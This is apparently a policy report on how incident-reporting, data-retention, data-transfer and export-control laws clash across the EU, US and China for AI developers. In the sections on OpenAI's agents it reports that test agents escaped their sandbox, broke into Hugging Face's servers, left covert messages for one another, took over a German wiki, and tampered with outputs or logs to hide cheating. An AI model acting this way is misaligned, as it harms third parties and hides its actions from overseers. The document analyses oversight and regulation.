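| China's incident-reporting measures, 2025 | Operator of a network in mainland China: incidents above set thresholds, such as a leak of over a million people's data | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | National cyberspace and police authorities |
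| China's vulnerability rules, 2021 | Maker of a network product: security flaws in it | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2 days | Police and the national computer emergency team |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since September 2026 | Maker of a digital product: flaws that attackers are exploiting | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | Response teams in other member states |

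China's incident reporting rules apply to whoever runs the affected network. If an American developer's agent broke into a Shanghai company's network, the Shanghai company would normally have to file the four-hour report.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report near misses, according to a comparison by Gomez and others that Schwab and colleagues summarise. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually.

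### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to find them.

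Warning signs had been appearing for two months. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the messages. A security alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The store went down on 4 July, and staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and on 6 July reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. Testing resumed the next day.

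On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a computing cluster. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. Hugging Face still could not tell which model was behind it.

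Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began investigating after another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July, and four days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

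### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

The severity of the breach supports the first half of that argument, since the agents compromised another company's production systems. So does the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the one model of the two that OpenAI did not describe as pre-release. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider places a model on the market. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The AI Office might reply that the model was essential to OpenAI's products, but that would again raise the unsettled question of internal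 models.

The same article describes how OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. Nobody had shown any theft or measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any.

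California's law has nearly the opposite gap. It covers a frontier model from the start of training, so it would not matter that the research model was unreleased. But the break-in caused no known injury and nothing close to a catastrophe. Only the deception category might fit, because OpenAI's technical report describes models tampering with their outputs or logs to hide that they had cheated. The exclusion for tests might not apply, since the test measured hacking rather than deception, but officials would still need evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk.

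The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would more clearly have excluded the incident. Lawmakers introduced the bill on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach in support of it, but it would require reports of listed events only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The draft dates from three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

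### A timetable for one break-in

Suppose that a San Francisco developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers at hour zero, through a flaw in widely used software. The developer notices at once and tells both the victim and the software's maker. These reports could then fall due:

- **Hour 4:** The victim reports to a provincial cyberspace office, if its network is in mainland China and the damage passes the threshold.
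- **Hour 24:** The software's maker warns ENISA and a national response team, if the flaw counts as actively exploited. The developer alerts a suitable authority in California if the incident is a critical safety incident that puts someone in imminent danger.
- **Hour 48:** The maker reports the flaw to China's industry ministry, if it comes under the Chinese rules.
- **Hour 72:** From 2027, the developer reports to New York if this is a critical safety incident. The maker sends the EU more detail.
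- **Hour 120:** The developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office.
- **Hour 360:** The developer reports to California if this is a critical safety incident.

If the servers were in France and nobody was hurt, only the software maker's EU reports and the developer's report to the AI Office would probably remain. Even if every deadline applied, the companies could meet them all by working to the earliest, so the deadlines do not truly conflict. However, the reports may be inconsistent, because one written at hour 72 may contain guesses that the company has corrected by hour 120. A record of what the company knew and when would help it explain the changes.

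The date of discovery matters more than most of these differences. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach a week after the activity there had ended. The Code counts from actual awareness of the model's role, even if a regulator might ask whether OpenAI should have understood the danger on 27 June. Counting from 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline fell on 25 July.

### A finding that one government wants kept secret

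In late July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. The attacks did not affect systems in use. Later findings were more sensitive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

 

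VandeHei adds that the Trump administration then asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) carries a Reuters story in which unnamed sources say all three paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic's pause reportedly began in October.

On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.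 The statement did not mention a pause.

The companies could lawfully refuse the NSA because its request is not a legal order. Refusing might still hurt them, since VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A developer that left a finding out of an EU report because the NSA asked it to could not argue, as China's vitamin C exporters did, that the law compelled it.

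EU law probably did not require a report of these findings either, because Article 55 covers serious incidents and a weakness that researchers find in a test has not yet harmed anyone. The laws would truly conflict only if an agent used such a weakness in a reportable attack and a binding US order forbade the developer to give the AI Office information that EU law required.

The NSA is considering rules that could bring the second step closer. According to Geo News, they include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and giving the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. A first-look rule with no time limit could turn an ordinary deadline into a true conflict, because the developer might have to report to Brussels before the NSA finished its review. Clearances could also prevent a developer's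 European staff from reading the finding they had to report. One of Reuters' sources warned that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

### Flaws and technical details that cannot cross a border

China's vulnerability rules require reports, but they also bar people and organisations that find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Shanghai developer's agent used an unknown flaw to break into a German company, the developer could tell the software's maker but might not be able to explain the flaw to the AI Office. It could still report the break-in within five days and leave out the flaw until the maker had published a fix. The laws would conflict only if the AI Office insisted on the details before then.

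Chinese officials have shown that they expect to hear about security flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the internet uses, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Alibaba could have told both the foundation and the ministry, so the two-day rule alone would not have caused a conflict.

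American export controls cover some technology for building hacking tools, but they exempt vulnerability disclosure and the exchange of information needed to respond to a cyber incident. That exemption helps a developer warning a victim or a software maker. It is less certain to cover a detailed report to the AI Office, because the office does not repair hacked servers. A description of what happened, whom it affected and what the developer did about it should rarely need a licence, but working attack code or the internals of a controlled model might.

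### Ways to report without telling everything

Staged reporting is the easiest way to handle missing or restricted information. Under the Code of Practice, a developer sends a short initial report, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This gives the developer time to seek a licence or wait for a software fix. In the meantime, the AI Office may know that a break-in occurred without knowing whether other models could repeat it.

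Redaction can protect a secret for longer. A developer might tell the AI Office that its agent exploited a flaw in a common encryption protocol, describe the damage and the remedy, and withhold the method. The office could review the response but couldn't verify that the remedy works. The Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information, as The Next Web notes. A developer would therefore be safer stating what it had withheld and under which law.

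The AI Act leaves member states responsible for their own national security and excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security, but these exceptions do not excuse a provider from reporting because a foreign government wants something kept secret. In the United States, a valid federal order would override a conflicting state duty to report, so California and New York might receive a less detailed report or none.

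### The OECD's common framework

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory, include the date, the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The framework can make reports easier to compare, but it is voluntary, sets no deadline and names no regulator.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, which also covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property or the environment. The OECD separately defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The German wiki would fit that category more easily than the AI Act's definition. California sets much higher thresholds than the OECD, except in its category for deception, which does not require actual harm. China's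 rules apply to damaged networks and flawed products, whether or not AI was involved.

In its draft guidance (2025), the European Commission aims to follow the OECD framework wherever possible, but the guidance covers high-risk AI systems under Article 73, not the models covered by Article 55. The Commission also asked for examples of overlap with other reporting regimes (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A developer could build its internal record around the OECD's criteria and draw each government's report from it, but it would still have to decide separately whether each law required a report.

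### What regulators would probably learn about the next incident

Suppose a commercially available American model causes a serious cybersecurity breach in the EU before the end of 2027. If no US order restricts the details, there is perhaps a four in five chance that the AI Office would receive an initial report within five days of the developer recognising its model's role. If a binding US order made the central technical details secret, the office would still be more likely than not to receive an outline on time, but its chance of getting the full details within a year seems closer to one in ten.

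It is harder to predict whether a developer will report an incident involving only an unreleased model. OpenAI told the Commission about both the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and outside researchers had found the wiki. Such incidents are not rare. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. If the next incident stays inside the developer's own systems and nobody outside notices, the AI Office will probably not hear about it within the Code's deadlines.

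## Storing, moving and deleting user data under opposed rules

To report an incident, a developer needs a record of what its model did and who was using it. Developers therefore usually log users' prompts and the model's outputs, along with account details, network addresses and times. Automated classifiers scan these safety logs for signs of misuse, such as requests for working malware, and human reviewers read some of the conversations they flag. If someone splits a cyberattack into 20 ordinary coding questions and asks them from five accounts, each conversation may look harmless, and an investigator may notice the attack only by comparing the accounts over several weeks.

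Auditors and regulators use such records too. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists monitoring after release, which includes collecting user feedback and information about breaches, among the commitments in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that claims to block nearly all dangerous requests can hardly prove it without keeping some of those requests.

Deleting logs quickly can also destroy evidence of an attack. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API logs within 30 days. In the Hugging Face case, about eight weeks passed between the agents' first escape to the internet and the day the two companies traced the break-in to OpenAI. A customer's attack could take as long to discover, and with 30-day retention, the logs of how it began would already be gone.

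User logs contain details of people's illnesses, family quarrels and business plans. The GDPR lets companies keep such personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, but the country's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully keeping inputs that can identify users.

### The order to keep deleted chats

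*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train models. The newspaper and other publishers also alleged that people could use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and they wanted the chat logs as evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI keep all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that privacy laws around the world provide for such deletions.

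On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where privacy laws might require deletion. Three days later she declined to reconsider. She had earlier suggested that a user who got round a plaintiff newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence, and she thought OpenAI had not addressed that possibility.

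The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their prompts.

OpenAI (2025) formally objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people for the sake of speculation. It wrote that the publishers had no evidence that users deleted chats to hide infringement, and had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. At that rate, a sample of 20 million chats would contain at most 1,200 relevant ones. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he found it a "permissible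 inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

Foreign law played little part in this argument. OpenAI's objection did not rely on the GDPR, and neither of Wang's two May orders weighed the comity factors from *Aérospatiale*. In response to a question on its website about whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said it had to follow the law but was challenging the demand.

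OpenAI could have credibly argued that there was a true conflict. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, and its exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law. Another exception covers data that a company needs for legal claims, which might include claims in an American lawsuit. OpenAI could have used that exception to keep a chat that reproduced a newspaper article, but it would have struggled to justify keeping a German user's deleted questions about an illness.

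The two sides settled before anyone had to decide the matter. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September, 136 days after that duty began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The exception did not cover accounts linked to web domains listed by the publishers, including some British and Spanish ones. European users thus got better treatment than Americans, but because this came from an agreement between the parties, it sets no precedent for the next developer.

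The publishers also obtained chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. In January 2026 Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

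OpenAI may not have fully obeyed the preservation order. In July, the New York Times filed *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), which alleges that OpenAI kept deleting logs, including some that the parties had selected for the 20 million sample. The motion is an opponent's account, but it quotes Wang as saying in February that there was "an ongoing issue" about compliance. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that in November the copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling.

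### Three sets of limits on moving data

China combines data localisation, a duty to store certain data inside the country, with government review of exports. Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal information and "important data" in mainland China and pass a security assessment before sending them abroad. Since March 2024, the duties of other companies have depended mainly on how many people's data they export in a year:

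- **Under 100,000 people, with nothing sensitive:** no filing.
- **100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information about fewer than 10,000:** a standard contract filed with the authorities, or certification.
- **Above either upper limit, or any important data:** a security assessment, which officials should normally finish within 45 working days of accepting the application.

Sensitive information includes health, finances and precise location, all of which people mention to chatbots. A developer that exported complete chat logs could therefore need an assessment even if it had only 10,000 Chinese users.

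The GDPR's transfer rules, which were at issue in the *Schrems* cases, have no such thresholds and apply even to one European's data. The European Commission has never declared China's protection adequate, so a company sending data there must use a safeguard, such as the standard contractual clauses, or qualify for one of a few narrow exceptions. Letting staff abroad read data on a European server can also count as a transfer. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because employees in China had remote access to Europeans' data and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there.

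The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule, which took effect on 8 April 2025, restricts how Americans and American companies may give China, Russia and four other countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The thresholds for what counts as a large amount include data on 100,000 people for combinations of ordinary identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial data and 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers. The rule bans selling such data to these recipients. An American company may still hire people or companies tied to the six countries for work involving the data, but only under federal security requirements designed to keep them from seeing it in usable form.

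Under these rules, a company still has a lawful way to make most internal transfers, so the rules alone seldom create a true conflict. But American and European law discourage sending safety logs to China, and Chinese law discourages sending them out of the country.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. Its website still worked in Italy, and the authority concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to Italians. On 30 January, the authority ordered the company to stop processing their data.

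The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists grounds that go well beyond storage in China. DeepSeek had no EU representative, published its privacy policy only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. It could have fixed most of these problems without breaking any Chinese law. The Garante also opened a fuller investigation. In June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app in Germany because DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data would be adequately protected in China.

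DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea. It stopped new downloads there on 15 February, The Asia Business Daily reported. In April the privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company in the same group as TikTok. DeepSeek said it had shared information with Volcano to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April, according to The Express Tribune.

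The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano and appoint a South Korean representative. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explained that accepting these recommendations within 10 days would have the same legal effect as receiving a correction order. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* said DeepSeek had partly accepted the recommendations, whereas Lee's *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (2025) reported a formal notice of acceptance. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

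The outcomes probably differed more because of how DeepSeek responded than because of the two countries' laws. DeepSeek denied that Italian regulators had any authority over it, but in South Korea it changed its policy and was back in the app stores within about ten weeks.

### One investigation across three regions

Suppose an American developer keeps logs in Virginia, Frankfurt and Shanghai. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the Shanghai logs better fit a multinational cloud company. A classifier in Virginia flags an American account whose user is building malware to attack hospitals. An investigator finds an email address and some distinctive code, and suspects the user has accomplices elsewhere.

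| Step | Data that moves | Legal basis the transfer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Virginia asks Frankfurt to search its logs | The American's email address and the code | No special basis under US transfer rules |
| 2. Frankfurt sends back its matches | German account names | A GDPR ground for the investigation, probably "legitimate interests", plus the Data Privacy Framework or standard clauses |
| 3. An analyst in Virginia reads the German chats remotely | The chats, though the files stay in Frankfurt | The same as for step 2 |
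| 4. Virginia asks Shanghai to search | The American and German email addresses | For the German data, safeguards that still work under Chinese law; for the American data, nothing special below the bulk thresholds |
| 5. Shanghai sends back its matches | Chinese account names and chats | A ground under Chinese privacy law and notice to users; a standard contract or certification if the chats are sensitive; an assessment above the thresholds |
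| 6. The developer gives its findings to the FBI | Evidence from all three regions | A GDPR ground for the German data; Chinese approval for records still stored in Shanghai |

Five of the six steps need a legal basis for the transfer, and a developer that starts looking for one after the malware appears will probably be too late. If its contracts and notices are already in place, the developer could complete the first three steps in hours. The steps involving China are less certain, because the developer would have to judge whether Chinese law undermines the protection it promised its German users and whether any of the Chinese data is "important".

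The rules make it much easier to investigate a known suspect than to routinely scan everyone's chats in one place. Developers often find their first suspect through such scanning.

### What developers lose by moving less data

Storing each region's logs on local servers reduces transfers but makes a campaign spread across regions harder to detect. Suppose a developer monitors a million suspicious patterns, each of which appears by chance in an average of six innocent accounts a week, two in each of three regions. If matches are independent, a worldwide alarm set at 20 accounts would produce about five false alarms a week across all the patterns, and would easily catch a campaign of 30 accounts. If that campaign were spread evenly, each regional system would hold only ten of its accounts, so the developer might lower the threshold to seven. The three systems would then produce roughly 14,000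 false alarms a week, which could overwhelm reviewers, although real patterns are messier than this example.

Local storage also gives limited protection against foreign orders. Under the CLOUD Act, an American court can demand logs stored in Frankfurt if the American parent company controls them. Logs stored in Shanghai would be open to the Chinese authorities as well. The OpenAI settlement shows that a developer can at least sort logs by region, which made it possible to exempt European users' logs from the duty to preserve them.

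If a local team reviews German chats, an analyst in Virginia doesn't need to read them. But the developer must then train people in several places to recognise the same rare threats, and each team may miss threats that only the others have seen. In China, the team would also have to report illegal use of the service to the authorities, which might be more dangerous for a political dissident than a transfer of data abroad. A local team protects logs from an order to the parent company only if the parent cannot retrieve them, and a safety department would be reluctant to give up that access.

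Pseudonymised logs replace names and account numbers with codes. If every region derives the codes with the same secret key, one email address always produces the same code, so teams can link accounts without seeing the address. An order to hand over the key would undo most of this protection. The text of a chat can also identify its author, but removing too much of it makes it useless. The publishers' sanctions motion quotes Wang as calling the 20 million chats, as OpenAI first produced them, "unusable" because of the redactions. The GDPR generally still applies to anyone who can reverse the codes, and the American bulk-data rule covers coded and even encrypted data.

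Developers can also share findings without raw data. Staff in Frankfurt might send staff in Virginia the malware's code and a description of how the attacker got round the safeguards, but leave out the chats and names. A foreign court that ordered the recipients to disclose everything would learn little about any user. However, the recipients could not check whether the Frankfurt staff had misunderstood the conversation, so they might repeat the mistake and block innocent customers.

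IAPP's *South Korea’s PIPC flexes its muscles* describes how the South Korean regulator cited an illegal transfer of Kakao Pay customers' data to China when it ordered the deletion of a model. A developer that trained a misuse detector on unlawfully exported chats could lose the detector as well as the chats, so sharing a trained classifier is riskier than it may seem.

The best compromise is probably to run the same detectors in every region, exchange coded identifiers and written findings, and open raw chats across borders only in serious cases. This would recover much of the detection ability lost with regional storage, though it would be slower than one global database. Keeping no logs would best protect users from foreign orders. The developer could still block a dangerous request as it arrived, but could not later reconstruct an attack that its classifier missed.

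### If the rules tighten

If the EU's Court of Justice annuls the Data Privacy Framework before the end of 2027, there is perhaps a nine in ten chance that the large American developers will keep moving at least some European safety logs to the United States, mostly under standard contractual clauses. Companies kept transferring data after the court annulled the two previous frameworks, and a developer that stopped monitoring European users would risk failing its duties under the AI Act.

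If another American court ordered a developer to keep deleted chats from users worldwide, the order would more likely than not stop covering most Europeans within a year. This would be more likely if the developer cited the GDPR at the outset and offered a workable sample of chats. A Chinese developer that kept Europeans' chats in China and denied that EU law applied would probably face at least one new restriction within a year. If it appointed a representative and stored the chats in Europe, it might avoid a ban, but it could not safely give staff in Beijing free access to them. Under any of these conditions, developers seem unlikely to routinely pool raw logs from China, Europe and the United States. There is perhaps a one in twenty chance that any frontier developer openly does so by the end of 2027.

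## Serving foreign users under export controls

Export controls can stop a developer from serving some of its customers. US export law had mostly dealt with goods, software and technical know-how sent abroad or shown to foreigners. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied it to people who use an AI model over the internet, and Anthropic switched off two models worldwide.

### Eighteen days in June

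Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that users could get round the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned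 of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

The order took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained under export controls, so a foreign researcher at Anthropic could apparently work with Mythos 5 again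 but not with Fable 5.

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method of bypassing the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

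The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* connects the decision to security commitments by the company. Anthropic published four:

- to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them;
- to tell the government quickly about serious ways round the safeguards, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them;
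- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with the government and competitors on a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic presented these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it is unclear whether any of them legally binds the company. They may not need to be binding, because Lutnick or a successor could send another letter if Anthropic dropped any of them.

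### What each side said

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

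In the letter, Lutnick gave a more specific reason, which was that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, which had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that recalling a model for such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the government treated every developer alike. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this power should come from a statute with a fair and transparent process.

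The two sides also disagree about what happened on the phone. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials first asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes and gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides' accounts could be roughly accurate if Anthropic refused to withdraw the model that evening but was willing to fix it.

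The public evidence on how serious the weakness was favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration that had worried officials. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. That evaluation does not appear to be public.

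### The law that Lutnick cited

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Sending any of these out of the United States is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the word "release" matters a great deal here. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that having access to technology does not by itself reveal it.

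BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a published list. An "is informed" letter is much faster because BIS uses it to tell one company privately that the company now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

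Lutnick relied on two provisions. Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This applies even to items that are not on the control list. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used it.

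Section 744.22 is an awkward basis for a worldwide order. Neither Canada nor France is among the countries it covers, so the government would have to argue that a user in Toronto might pass the model's abilities to Chinese intelligence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign intelligence services has some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify an order covering every foreign person.

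Section 4817 has no such geographical limit, and it mentions telling a person that they need a licence as one form of interim control. The difficulty with relying on it is procedural. In a letter dated 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they read the section as requiring (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review.

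### Whether weights, outputs and access are exports

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) called its legal basis plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* but asked what the government was treating as an export. The legal analysis differs for the weights, the model's outputs and API access.

**Weights.** Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit, because they are the technology itself. Copying Fable 5's weights to a server in Frankfurt would be an export on almost any reading, and giving a copy to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. Mayer Brown notes a gap in the argument. Technology must be "required" to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick named none. The government could reply that nobody can run the model without its weights. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could use an exemption for software that is already widely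 available. That defence seems better suited to open-weight models, since Anthropic had given the public the model's answers but no copies of the model. A control on weights would hardly affect ordinary customers, who never receive them.

**Outputs.** Some of a model's answers might also count as technology. If a model told a user in Lagos how to build a hacking tool that the regulations control, the information would cross a border even though the model did not. Rozenshtein thinks such outputs arguably fall under the regulations. That would justify blocking certain answers to foreign users, but a ban on translations and recipes needs the further argument that the developer's filters are too weak to separate them from dangerous answers. The dispute between Anthropic and the government was about the strength of those filters. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models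 and did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build.

API customers do not get access to a model's weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website in June.

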